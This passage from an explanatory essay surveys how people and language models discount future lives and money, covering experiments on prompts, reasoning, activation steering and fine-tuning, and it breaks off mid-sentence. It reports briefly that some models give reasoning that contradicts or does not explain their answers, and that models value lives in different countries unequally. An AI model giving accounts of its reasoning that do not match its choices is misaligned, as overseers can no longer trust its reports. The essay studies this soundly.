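Changing the form of the question can make the discounting disappear. A later survey of 401 people compared seven ways of asking about lives now and lives in future generations, many of which showed no preference for the present generation. People who named the equivalent number of future lives discounted less than people who chose between two programmes. The questions differ in whether they prompt people to think about uncertainty or exclude it. The figure of 44 lives for one therefore partly reflects how the question was asked, and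 a single wording would be just as poor a basis for conclusions about a model.

In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future well-being from discounting that of other people who will be alive later. A woman of forty who would rather avoid a year of back pain now than at seventy is choosing between times in her own life, while a ministry that treats back pain this year but not in 2056 is choosing between different people. The ministry's choice need not reflect pure time preference, which would mean giving people's health less weight just because it comes later. It could prefer to treat people now because patients in 2056 will be older on average and would gain fewer healthy years from the treatment.

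### How many generations count

Another approach is to ask how far ahead moral concern should reach. The Haudenosaunee Confederacy, a union of indigenous nations in North America, traditionally holds that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues ran five studies with 3,876 participants in total to test how close ordinary Americans come to this principle.

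The first study asked roughly 600 people how many future generations "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions, with a generation defined as everyone born within 25 years. About a fifth of them had shown on a separate questionnaire that their concern for future people does not fade with distance. This group's average answer was 19, and the other participants' average was nine. The second study asked about government decisions, and the averages were 14 and eight. The larger group's answers varied so widely, with a standard deviation about twice the average, that a few very high numbers must have pulled its averages up. A typical participant probably named fewer than nine generations.

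Another study collected ratings of moral concern, from 0 to 3, for the present generation and each of the next 50. In the larger group, average concern stayed at 1 or above for seven generations and was 0.92 for the eighth. Law and colleagues describe 0.92 as near zero, though it is nearly a third of the maximum rating. They find the match with the seventh-generation principle striking, but it depends on using 1 as the cutoff.

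The form of the question also affected people's answers here. When people had 100 points of concern to divide, they gave more than half to the present generation and the rest to the next 100 generations combined. A short exercise extended people's concern from about 250 years into the future to about 1,000. In the exercise, they imagined clearing broken glass from a hiking trail and then reflected on arguments about duties to future people.

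None of these answers gives a discount rate. Someone can say that the seventh generation should count and still give it very little weight. At the 3.8 percent that Cropper's median respondent applied over a century, a life saved 175 years from now has about 1/770 of the weight of a life saved today. A chatbot that readily agrees that future generations matter is likely to have the same gap between what it says and the weight it gives them, since it can agree without giving anything up or revealing how many future lives it would require in exchange for one now.

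### Voting for a person's long-term interests

Researchers have begun to ask models for judgments that combine effects at different dates. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used political theory's distinction between delegates, who vote as the people they represent would, and trustees, who vote for what they believe is good for those people. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, and four models then voted on their behalf on 15 policies. Experts broadly agree on five of these policies, including vaccination and limits on carbon emissions. The other ten, including immigration and the minimum wage, are contested.

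As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored the effects of a "yes" and a "no" on that person's welfare from 0 to 100, in one version for each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores with the formula

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for years 25 to 30. The vote goes to the option with the higher total. This is exponential discounting in five-year steps, and α is the share of value that remains after each step. An α of 1 means no discounting, and an α of 0.8 means a discount rate of about 4.5 percent a year.

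Suppose a model gives the following scores to a tax that is costly at first and pays off later.

| Vote | Years 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| No | 60 | 58 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

With no discounting, "yes" wins by 350 to 316. With α at 0.5, "no" wins by 113 to 91. The result changes when α is about 0.83, equivalent to a discount rate of 3.7 percent a year, even though the model's forecast of the effects stays the same.

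In a simpler version the model gave each option one short-term and one long-term score, and the total was

U(α) = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Here α has the opposite meaning, because an α of 1 ignores the long term entirely.

On contested policies, trustees that gave the most weight to the long term voted more like the model's own default, the vote it gave when asked for its opinion without a biography. Agreement with the default rose from 63 percent as a delegate to 83 percent as a trustee for GPT-4o, and from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59 to 92 percent. Agreement with the default rose most for voters whose biographies made them Republicans, from 19 percent of ballots when the models acted as delegates to 62 percent when they acted as trustees.

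On the policies where experts agree, trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. For example, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. But every model's default already matched the experts' view on all five policies, so we can't tell from these results whether the trustees showed better long-term judgment or just drifted towards what the model would have chosen anyway. The same drift appears on the contested policies, where experts don't agree, which makes drift a more plausible explanation here too.

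Fulay and colleagues chose the value of α themselves, so the experiment does not measure how models discount. But it does show that asking a model to consider the long term can lead it to forecast what will be good for someone in 25 years, and its political opinions can affect its scores through that forecast. A model could give future welfare full weight and still serve future people badly if it misjudged what they would need. The experiment also covers only 30 years and the voter's own welfare, so it leaves out anyone not yet born.

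### Life stories, donations and careers

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which life they would prefer for themselves in each of several pairs of life stories. The lives differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the values it put on several of the features were similar to those of the human respondents.

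The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can beat a human predictor just by matching the majority view. If 70 percent of people prefer one of two stories, two people picked at random agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks the more popular story agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time.

Length of life is related to discounting because extra years come at the end. A human experiment registered in *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025) randomly varied the age at death and lifetime income in each story. This can show how much income people would give up for a longer life, but inferring a discount rate from it is much harder. A reader may put a low value on the years from 80 to 90 because they are late or because she expects poor health then. Comparing stories of two equally long lives with the same five years of hardship,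 early in one and late in the other, would test timing more directly.

In May 2026 a researcher asked ten configurations of seven models where they would give money, and then which jobs are morally best. Eight of the ten put global health first for giving, and none put a catastrophic risk first. But six ranked work against a catastrophic risk, such as dangerous AI or engineered pandemics, as the best job or tied for best.

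The career answers don't establish concern for future generations, because a pandemic would also kill people alive today and the models gave no weights for present and future lives. If concern for the distant future drove the career answers, we would expect it to affect the donation answers as well. The difference between the two more likely reflects what people usually write about each subject. The comparison used only one answer per question. Later attempts with slightly different wording or the free version of a model gave noticeably different results.

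### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering*, the source of the hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o's choices about money, also describes a method that could in principle give a discount rate for lives. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare how models value the lives of people in different countries. They gave models many pairs of outcomes, each describing a number of people saved from terminal illness, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

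The first step turns these choices into a score for each outcome. The method assumes that a model's valuation of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best fit all the choices.

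The second step fits a curve to the scores for each group of people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved, and a and b differ for each group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of their N values when their scores are equal. By this method, GPT-4o appeared to treat about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life.

One could apply the same method to "lives saved this year" and "lives saved in 2126". If the two curves have the same a, then N lives now equal N × e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives later, and the discount rate is (b₁ − b₂)/a divided by 100 years. If a = 1, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 0.5, one life now equals about 4.5 lives a century later, a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year.

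The curve can make the discount rate depend on the number of lives. If a were 1 for lives now and 0.8 for lives later, and b were the same for both, one life now would equal one life later, but 1,000 lives now would equal about 5,600 later. The discount rate would be zero for a single life and 1.7 percent a year for a thousand. A researcher would have to check whether the model's discount rate really varies this way or whether the curve fits badly.

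A greater problem is that the prompt describes two observations about the world and does not say that choosing one group means the other dies. A model may therefore compare two pieces of news rather than choose whom to save. An independent rerun of the experiment stated in each option both who would be saved and who would die, which greatly reduced the differences for GPT-4o.

| Comparison | Original wording | With deaths stated |
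|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |

The original paper's lead author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed background. He said a prompt that states the deaths describes different states, so the numbers should change somewhat. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether one option excludes the other. He also said that models have no single utility function, and that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one.

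This defence of the measurements is fair, but it makes them much less alarming. Preferring one piece of news to another is different from being willing to let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. The groups stayed in the same order under the new wording, so the models may well have a mild bias, though its size is unknown.

The same ambiguity would be worse in a comparison across dates. News that doctors saved 1,000 people from a terminal illness in 2126 implies that humanity still exists and has working hospitals, which is good, and that the illness still kills people, which is bad. A model could like or dislike the news for either reason without discounting anyone's life. Researchers therefore have to specify that both groups exist and are ill whichever one the model chooses to save, and that the other group will die.

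The rerun also indicates how large the error could be. If a change of wording moved the ratio between future and present lives from 6.2 to 1.7, the implied yearly discount rate would drop from 1.8 to 0.5 percent for a 100-year delay, and from 18 to 5 percent for a ten-year delay. Long delays make the yearly rate less sensitive to wording, which is a good reason to include them.

### A test with lives at different dates

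None of the model experiments described above makes a model choose between lives saved at different dates. A direct test could adapt the question from the 1990s. A health ministry can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A saves 100 people this year, but N other people die of the same disease in 2126. Programme B saves those N people, but the 100 people die this year. The model may choose A or B, or answer that they are equally good.

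The prompt should state several further facts:

- Both groups will exist and fall ill whichever programme the ministry chooses.
- Each programme is certain to work, and no future treatment could save the later group.
- The ministry cannot save the money, invest it or spend it on anything else.
- Everyone in both groups is 60 and would live another 20 healthy years.
- The population is the same size at both dates.

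The age of the people saved matters for two reasons. Cropper and colleagues found that the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds, so a model that imagined different ages for people saved now and people saved later would appear to discount time. Saving young people now could also lead to more births, and so to more people later, which is much less likely if the people saved are 60.

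The delays could be 1, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 500 years. The values of N have to be close together near 100 and spread widely above it. For a 100-year delay, the indifference point is 111 lives at a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, 272 at 1 percent, and about 14,800 at 5 percent. Some values should be below 100, to detect models that favour the future. The 500-year question works only for discount rates below about 3.6 percent, because at higher rates the indifference point exceeds the number of people alive today.

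To find out how much of any discounting comes from doubt about the future, a researcher would ask the question in three ways: without mentioning certainty, with both programmes certain, and with an 80 percent chance that the later programme works. In the third version, a model that maximises the expected number of lives should require 125 future lives to match 100 present ones. If a model requires 400 future lives when the prompt doesn't mention certainty and 110 when both programmes are certain, the implied rate over a century falls from 1.4 to 0.1 percent a year, and most of the apparent discounting came from doubt.

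Population growth can imitate discounting even more exactly. Suppose a model ranks programmes by the share of the population they save. If the population grows at a rate g, then 100 people now are the same share as 100 × e^(gt) people after t years. The model's choices will look exactly like exponential discounting at the rate g, even though time itself doesn't affect them. Running the test once with a stable population and once with a population that doubles by 2126 would reveal this, because the model would require twice as many future lives in the second case.

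To catch careless answers, the researcher would also include a version in which both programmes save people this year, in two regions of the same country. The indifference point should then be 100, and any departure from that reflects noise or the order of the options. She would analyse each order separately and repeat every question at least 20 times, with and without written reasoning. She would also have the model name N itself in some versions, since people discount less when they name the number themselves.

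A model that chooses to save 101 future lives over 100 present ones may give every life equal weight, or it may have failed to consider the dates. To distinguish these, a researcher can instruct the model to discount future lives at 2 percent a year. If the future lives are a century away, the model should then choose them over 100 present lives only when there are at least 739 of them. A model that follows this instruction, but chooses the 101 future lives without it, can take the date into account but does not do so by default.

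The table sets out the main patterns and the most natural explanation of each.

| Pattern in the answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Indifference at 100 lives for every delay and wording | equal weight for lives at all dates |
| More future lives required only when the prompt is silent about certainty | doubt about the future |
| Required lives double when the later population doubles | concern for shares of the population |
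| Required lives grow by a constant percentage a year, with all facts stated | exponential discounting of lives |
| Required lives grow quickly at first and more slowly later | hyperbolic discounting of lives |
| About 150 lives required for any delay, short or long | a single penalty for not being now, as in present bias |
| Present programme chosen whatever the value of N | a fixed rule, or a failure to compare the numbers |
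| Large changes when the wording changes | no stable weight to measure |

Similar questions could cover health and climate damage by replacing deaths with years of severe illness or homes lost to floods. The quantities should stay in these physical units, because if they were converted to dollars, the answer would again depend on interest rates and economic growth.

The most useful comparison would be with the same model's choices about money. The larger recent models discount money at around 5 percent a year when choosing for a user. If one of them also valued 100 lives now the same as 14,800 lives a century from now, it would probably be applying its discount rate for money to people. If it valued them the same as about 100 lives a century from now, its discount rate for money would be no guide to how it weighs future lives.

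## What changes a model's time preference: prompts, reasoning, training and steering

Researchers have tried to change how models weigh the future by rewording the prompt, having the model reason before it answers, altering its internal activity while it runs, and training it further. Most of the tests use choices about money or general statements about short-term and long-term goals. None measures how many lives saved later a model would accept in exchange for one life saved now.

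### Prompts

The most reliable method so far is to state an interest rate in the prompt, which the models in *EconEvals* nearly always applied correctly. General instructions to think about the future are much less effective.

Mazyaki and colleagues tested such instructions on 12 models from six companies. Each model saw a list of eight choices in which the later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment, due in one week, fell from 20 cents to 13 in steps of one cent. The model replied only with the number of the first choice in which it would wait for the later payment. The researchers converted this number into a weight, the share of its value that a payment keeps over the extra three weeks. A model that first waits when the sooner payment is 19 cents has a weight of 0.95, and the lowest weight on their scale is 0.62.

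They then added an instruction to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the results:

manipulability = average weight when future-oriented − average weight when present-oriented

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, the only two models in the group that reason before answering, came near the highest possible score of 0.33. GPT-4o discounted more steeply, not less, when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. This result is hard to interpret because its answers to any one prompt varied widely. GPT-4o can follow instructions about time, since it had no trouble applying a stated interest rate. It may have done worse here because the instruction was vague, or because it had to answer without any explanation.

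The scale is also too coarse to distinguish a discount rate of 5 percent from one of 50 percent. Someone who discounts at 89 percent a year values 20 cents in four weeks the same as 19 cents in one week, so anyone with a lower rate switches at 19 cents and gets the top weight. A model that already waits at 19 cents cannot score as more patient, so its manipulability depends entirely on how far the present-oriented instruction moves it.

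The two responsive models became somewhat more patient in the role of a finance minister and somewhat less patient when the prompt described a national disaster with scarce resources. Telling a model that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe made no difference to any of the 12 models.

Mazyaki and colleagues count this as a failure to personalise, but it may be good advice. A person's country reveals little about whether she has savings or debts, and a model that assumed Iranians were less patient than Americans would be stereotyping. A better test of personalisation would give the model facts that matter to the choice, such as a bill due in two weeks.

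DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini made future-oriented choices when prompted to act entirely as an AI agent. The researchers conclude that models that understand time orientation come to treat themselves as future-oriented. A simpler explanation is that an AI agent has no living expenses, so a model playing one has less reason to copy human impatience. The high return may also explain the choice to wait, since turning 19 cents into 20 in three weeks is a gain of about 5%. The finding comes from only two models.

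More detailed roles can change a model's choices in a realistic direction without making them realistic overall. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had two small Qwen models answer the Kirby questionnaire both as an adult with a stable job and as a long-term heroin user in treatment. The heroin-user role raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, close to the twofold difference Kirby found between heroin users and a comparison group. But the simulated heroin users, with k values of 0.0041 and 0.0025, were still several times as patient as Kirby's comparison group.

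The way a prompt describes the situation can also change a model's time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models investment questions, varying whether the decision belonged to an individual, the head of a household or a committee, and whether the prompt emphasised long-term thinking. When there was no deadline, some models' share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points between descriptions, while others hardly changed.

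### Written reasoning

Reasoning before answering made GPT-4 somewhat more patient in Goli and Singh's experiment, but its effects on the two small Qwen models were mixed. In one version of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' titration test, the model answered with a single word, "now" or "later". In the other, it could first write up to 200 tokens of reasoning. The table gives the number of items, out of 27, on which the search found a switching point, and their median daily k.

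| Model and role | Switching points, one word | Switching points, with reasoning | Median k, one word | Median k, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, adult with a job | 26 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, adult with a job | 8 | 12 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 | 13 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

With reasoning, Qwen3-4B nearly stopped responding to the size of the delayed offer. It repeatedly said that money today gives immediate access to cash, and it chose 19 dollars today over 380 dollars in 53 days. It also chose 31 dollars today over 85 dollars in a week and mentioned possible inflation, although prices would have to nearly triple in seven days to justify that choice. It still chose the 31 dollars when the delayed offer was 620 dollars.

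With reasoning, Qwen3-8B responded to the size of the offer on more items. The paper also describes the model as paradoxically patient in the role of a heroin user. In that role, with reasoning, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. It wrote that delaying gratification might help with recovery, and even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. It seems to have drawn on advice about recovering from addiction rather than on how heroin users typically choose.

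The role explains this patience better than the reasoning does. The role lowered the median k from 0.057 to 0.002 when the model answered in one word, and from 0.046 to 0.012 when the model reasoned. These medians cover different sets of items, so they are only a rough guide.

The count of switching points is also ambiguous. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switching point as extreme impatience, meaning that the model would not wait even for 20 times the immediate sum. But Qwen3-8B, reasoning as a heroin user, had no switching point on 14 items and took the immediate payment on only five of the original questions, so it was willing to wait for the original sum on at least nine of the 14.

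On another task, reasoning made almost no difference. When the investment question had no deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option 99 percent of the time with its built-in thinking mode off and 97 percent with it on.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that much of the reasoning in the titration test was after-the-fact justification, with something else determining the choice and the model producing plausible economic language to match. Their best evidence is that the reasoning sometimes contradicts the answer. For example, when offered 14 dollars today or 280 dollars in 19 days, Qwen3-4B wrote that it preferred the 14 dollars, gave a reason, and then answered "later".

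Such cases show that the reasoning did not fully determine the answer, but it must have had some influence, because allowing Qwen3-4B to reason cut its switching points from 26 to 10. Reasoning can therefore affect a choice but explain it poorly. Researchers could measure its influence by replacing it with an equally fluent argument for the other option and checking whether the answer changes.

A model can also give a sensible answer but a faulty explanation. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked Grok why it had chosen to wait for 20 cents instead of taking 19, it gave a calculation that discounted the 20 cents over three weeks and the 19 cents over one, although the 20 cents was four weeks away. Inferring the model's time preference from this calculation would give the wrong discount rate.

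### Finding time preference inside a model

Researchers can directly examine the internal calculations of an open model, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate thinking stage. The model represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations, and updates them in 36 successive layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

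Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. The researchers collected pairs of short texts, one about an immediate goal and one about a long-term goal, such as an organisation focusing on "firefighting and troubleshooting" or on "culture-building and capability development". They recorded the model's activations for each text and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. On new pairs, the classifier was about 80 percent accurate at the first layer and 99.2 percent accurate at layer 26. When they shuffled the labels before training, accuracy fell to about half, as expected if the original result was genuine.

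A successful probe shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of text, but not that it prefers either one. The pairs differ in more than timing, since culture-building sounds more strategic and ambitious than troubleshooting. The researchers acknowledge that the direction they found may reflect related features like these as well as time.

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the choice. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks how far the answer moves. In one example, the model could choose 20,000 dollars in six months or 500,000 dollars in ten years. It chose the 20,000 dollars when the prompt set a time horizon of eight months, and the 500,000 dollars when that sentence was absent. The researchers copied activations from the first run into the second and calculated

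recovery = (y_patched − y_without) / (y_with − y_without)

where y is the model's score for the early option minus its score for the late one. If y is 4 with the horizon, −6 without it and −1 after patching, recovery is 5/10, so the patch has moved the model halfway to the other answer. In the example, recovery rose from about 0.1 at layer 20 to about 1 at layer 24.

Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention part of layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by the feed-forward parts of layers 35 and 31 and the attention part of layer 21. The choice between the options forms at the tokens that end the user's message and open the reply. Before that point, the activations are ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. By the start of the reply, they have separated into two groups, one for each choice.

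Probing, patching and two faster approximations of patching all identified layers 17 to 35. Their agreement is good evidence that these layers matter, but the layers make up more than half of the network. They also carry unrelated information, since another probe predicted the reliability of a chain of mathematical reasoning from layers 19 to 31 with about 95 percent accuracy. The paper therefore does not isolate a part of the model specific to time.

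Another weakness of the eight-month example is that the patch may have transferred a tendency to choose the first option instead of a judgment about the deadline. The six-month option came first in the prompt, and in the deadline test this model mostly picked whichever option came first. Repeating the example with the options swapped would show which one the patch transferred.

There is less patching evidence about the model's default preference, because only ten of the 71 pairs had no time horizon in either prompt. The effect was weaker in those pairs and came mostly from attention in layers 21 and 22. The feed-forward parts seem to matter mainly when a prompt includes a time horizon.

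### Steering vectors

Once researchers have found a direction in the activations that separates short-term from long-term text, they can push the model along it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 26 for 300 long-term texts, subtracted the average for the 300 matching short-term texts, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a steering vector, v. While the model runs, they add it to the activations h at a chosen layer:

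h → h + αv

The strength α sets how hard they push, and a negative α pushes toward the short term.

To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a long-term and a short-term answer on 20 new prompts. Without steering, the model favoured the long-term answer by a factor of about 1.2. Steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised the factor to about 4, a 3.4-fold increase in the odds. These are averages per token of the answer's text, so they don't show how much more often the model would choose the long-term option. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, and much less well at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate.

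The researchers also steered the model while it answered 13 open questions, such as what a team facing a major organisational challenge should focus on. The model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered toward the long term, and stressed immediate communication and knowing the deadline when steered toward the short term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers on a scale from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 22 and a strength of 50, long-term steering raised the average rating by 2.2 points and short-term steering lowered it by 4.0. The rating criteria included how often words about time appeared, so part of this change may be in vocabulary.

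In trial runs at a strength of 60, the output became incoherent. The average difference between the long-term and short-term texts was about 30 units long at layer 26, so a strength of 50 already exceeds that difference. The paper calls its steering evidence "suggestive", which is fair given the small number of prompts.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, applied the same kind of steering to Qwen3-32B, a model about eight times as large. It also tested choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, a different kind of task from the one used to derive the vector. Steering strongly shifted the model's indifference point in both directions. This change in how the model traded amount against delay is better evidence of a change in time preference than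 a change in the wording of business advice.

Moderate steering also improved the larger model's results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans trips within constraints such as a budget. Planning a trip does not require choosing between earlier and later rewards, so the direction may affect something broader than patience, such as how thoroughly the model thinks ahead. Researchers who want to change only the discount rate would need to check for such side effects.

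Steering a model toward the long term also does not necessarily make it weigh all dates equally. If the steering is strong enough, the model might choose to save 50 people in a century over 100 people now, which would be discounting in reverse. To remove discounting of future lives this way, a researcher would have to adjust the strength until the model valued 100 lives now the same as 100 lives after a given delay, then check that the same strength worked for other delays.

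### Training

The evidence on training is less direct, because it concerns attitudes to risk and views about moral priorities rather than discount rates. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned an open model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to give it a chosen attitude to risk. Each question offered investments that differed in expected return and in standard deviation, which measures how widely the return could vary.

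In a standard version of the utility function for such choices, an investment with expected return m and standard deviation s has the value

V = m − (a/2)s²

where a is the degree of risk aversion. One investment might return 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The two are equally good when a is about 4.7, so a model trained to a target of 3 should choose the riskier one and a model trained to a target of 6 the safer one. Buchanan and Foster report that the fine-tuned model's choices matched their targets "with high precision".

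The same approach could plausibly set a discount rate. At a target rate of 2 percent a year, 110 dollars in four years is worth about 101.50 dollars now, and 110 dollars in six years is worth about 97.60. The training examples would therefore teach the model to choose 110 dollars in four years over 100 dollars now, but to choose 100 dollars now over 110 dollars in six years. It is less clear whether the model would apply the same rate to other kinds of question. Before fine-tuning, the models that Buchanan and Foster studied sometimes valued an option differently when its position in the list changed or when the list included a clearly worse option.

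*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. The study measured the default risk attitudes of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and analysed the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough. These attitudes come from the developers' whole training process, so the study cannot show which part of training produced them. However, models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that developers' training choices affect these attitudes.

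The researchers compared two standard tests of risk attitude with the advice that models gave on 508 real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career. One test, a survey about activities such as skydiving, predicted how risky the advice was. For each additional point on the survey's seven-point scale, a model was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. The other test, a set of choices between lotteries and certain payments, did not predict the advice. When the sums were small, many models calculated the expected values and picked the higher one, whatever their attitude to risk elsewhere.

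A model may treat a choice between 100 dollars now and 106 in a year as an interest calculation. Its answer may then show nothing about how it would advise someone on a career or a ministry on flood defences. Fine-tuning it on choices between payments at different dates could change its answers to such calculations and little else.

In the same study, models' survey answers were more closely linked to their advice when the models reasoned for longer. At the lowest reasoning setting, the survey no longer predicted how risky their written advice was. Reasoning may therefore make the attitudes of capable models more consistent, even though it made the small Qwen3-4B nearly indifferent to the size of an offer.

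Training can also shift a model's moral priorities without teaching it a rule for weighing dates. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examined how models pick up traits from human characters in stories. In one experiment, the stories showed a character's liking or dislike of spreadsheets only through body language. After training, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66 percent of the time if the characters liked spreadsheets, 43 percent if the stories were neutral, and 16 percent if the characters disliked spreadsheets.

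In another experiment, more closely related to discounting, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character argued either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. The first position is close to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The stories linked each character to a university through sweatshirts and cups. In one set of stories the future-focused characters came from elite universities, in another the present-focused characters did, and in a third the researchers assigned universities at random. They then tested the model with 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 choices between fictional charities.

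| Model | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Future-focused characters from elite universities | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Present-focused characters from elite universities | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The model moved toward the view of the characters from elite universities. *Story Imprinting* attributes this to an affinity effect, in which a model adopts more from characters who resemble the assistant it plays. In related experiments, models adopted more habits from helpful characters than from dismissive ones.

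The charity results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on the stories with random assignment gave the model no reason to favour either side, yet it raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16.3 to 69.2 percent. All of the stories raised this probability, including those in which the present-focused characters came from elite universities. The model evidently had no firm commitment to helping people alive today before fine-tuning, since balanced arguments changed its choices so much.

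These results do not give a discount rate either. In the published extracts, a future-focused character argues that even a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe for civilisation matters a great deal, and a present-focused character objects that claims about future populations are too uncertain. They disagree about scale and probability, so a model could adopt either view and still think that a life in 2126 matters as much as a life today.

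### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

One part of training has a name that invites confusion. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer or takes a series of actions, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The program adds up the rewards in an episode as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The formula has the same form as exponential discounting, so it is natural to suppose that a model trained with γ below 1 will be impatient about money or care less about future people.

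The formula, however, counts steps in the episode, not days or years. For a chatbot, a step is often a single token or a single action, such as running a search. If γ is 0.99, a reward at the end of a 500-token answer has a weight of about 0.007 at the first token. This may encourage the model to finish sooner, but it does not favor recommending 100 dollars today over 120 dollars in a month, because the reward for either recommendation comes after about the same number of tokens.

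A developer could train with a γ of 1, which means no discounting, and still reward the model for always recommending the immediate payment. Another could train with a γ of 0.5 and reward answers that give full weight to lives in 2126. In both cases, the model's attitude to calendar time would depend on which answers earned the reward.

The two kinds of discounting can coincide when the steps of an episode represent calendar time. Suppose a model learns to run a simulated shop in which each step is a month and the reward is that month's profit. With a γ of 0.99, profit a year away counts for about 11 percent less, so training favours strategies that earn money earlier. A researcher would still have to test whether this preference for earlier profit carried over to advice about a pension, or to choices between saving lives at different dates.

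## Why societies discount future benefits: growth, uncertainty and the risk of extinction

Measuring someone's discount rate does not show whether they have good reasons for it. Governments have to give reasons, because their decisions about flood defences and nuclear waste will affect people a century from now. Most of those reasons are forecasts: people will probably be richer by then, though nobody knows by how much, and there may be nobody left to benefit. Economists disagree on the separate ethical question of whether well-being should count for less just because it comes later.

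### The Ramsey rule

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save. The rule that economists later named after him gives a social discount rate for consumption. It starts from the idea that an extra 100 dollars does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

Suppose that an extra dollar does c^(−η) units of good for someone who consumes c a year. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for a person who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, it will be e^(gt) times today's level after t years, so an extra dollar will then do e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it does now. If society also discounts well-being at a rate ρ only because it comes later, the present weight of the later dollar is

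e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

This is exponential discounting at the rate

r = ρ + ηg

Pure time preference, ρ, is an ethical choice, and the growth rate, g, is a forecast. η measures aversion to inequality, meaning how much less a pound counts when it goes to someone richer, whether that person lives today or a century from now. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the British Treasury commissioned, therefore recommends using the same η, 1.25, both between people alive today and across time. A pound then counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income.

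A society can discount money heavily while treating all generations as equals. At 2 percent growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years. With η at 1 and no pure time preference, a pound received then is worth half a pound now, because the people who receive it will need it less. If consumption shrank instead, the growth term would be negative and a later pound would count for more than a pound today.

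### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, called for large and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale who had built one of the first models of the climate and the economy, favoured a slower start. They used these values:

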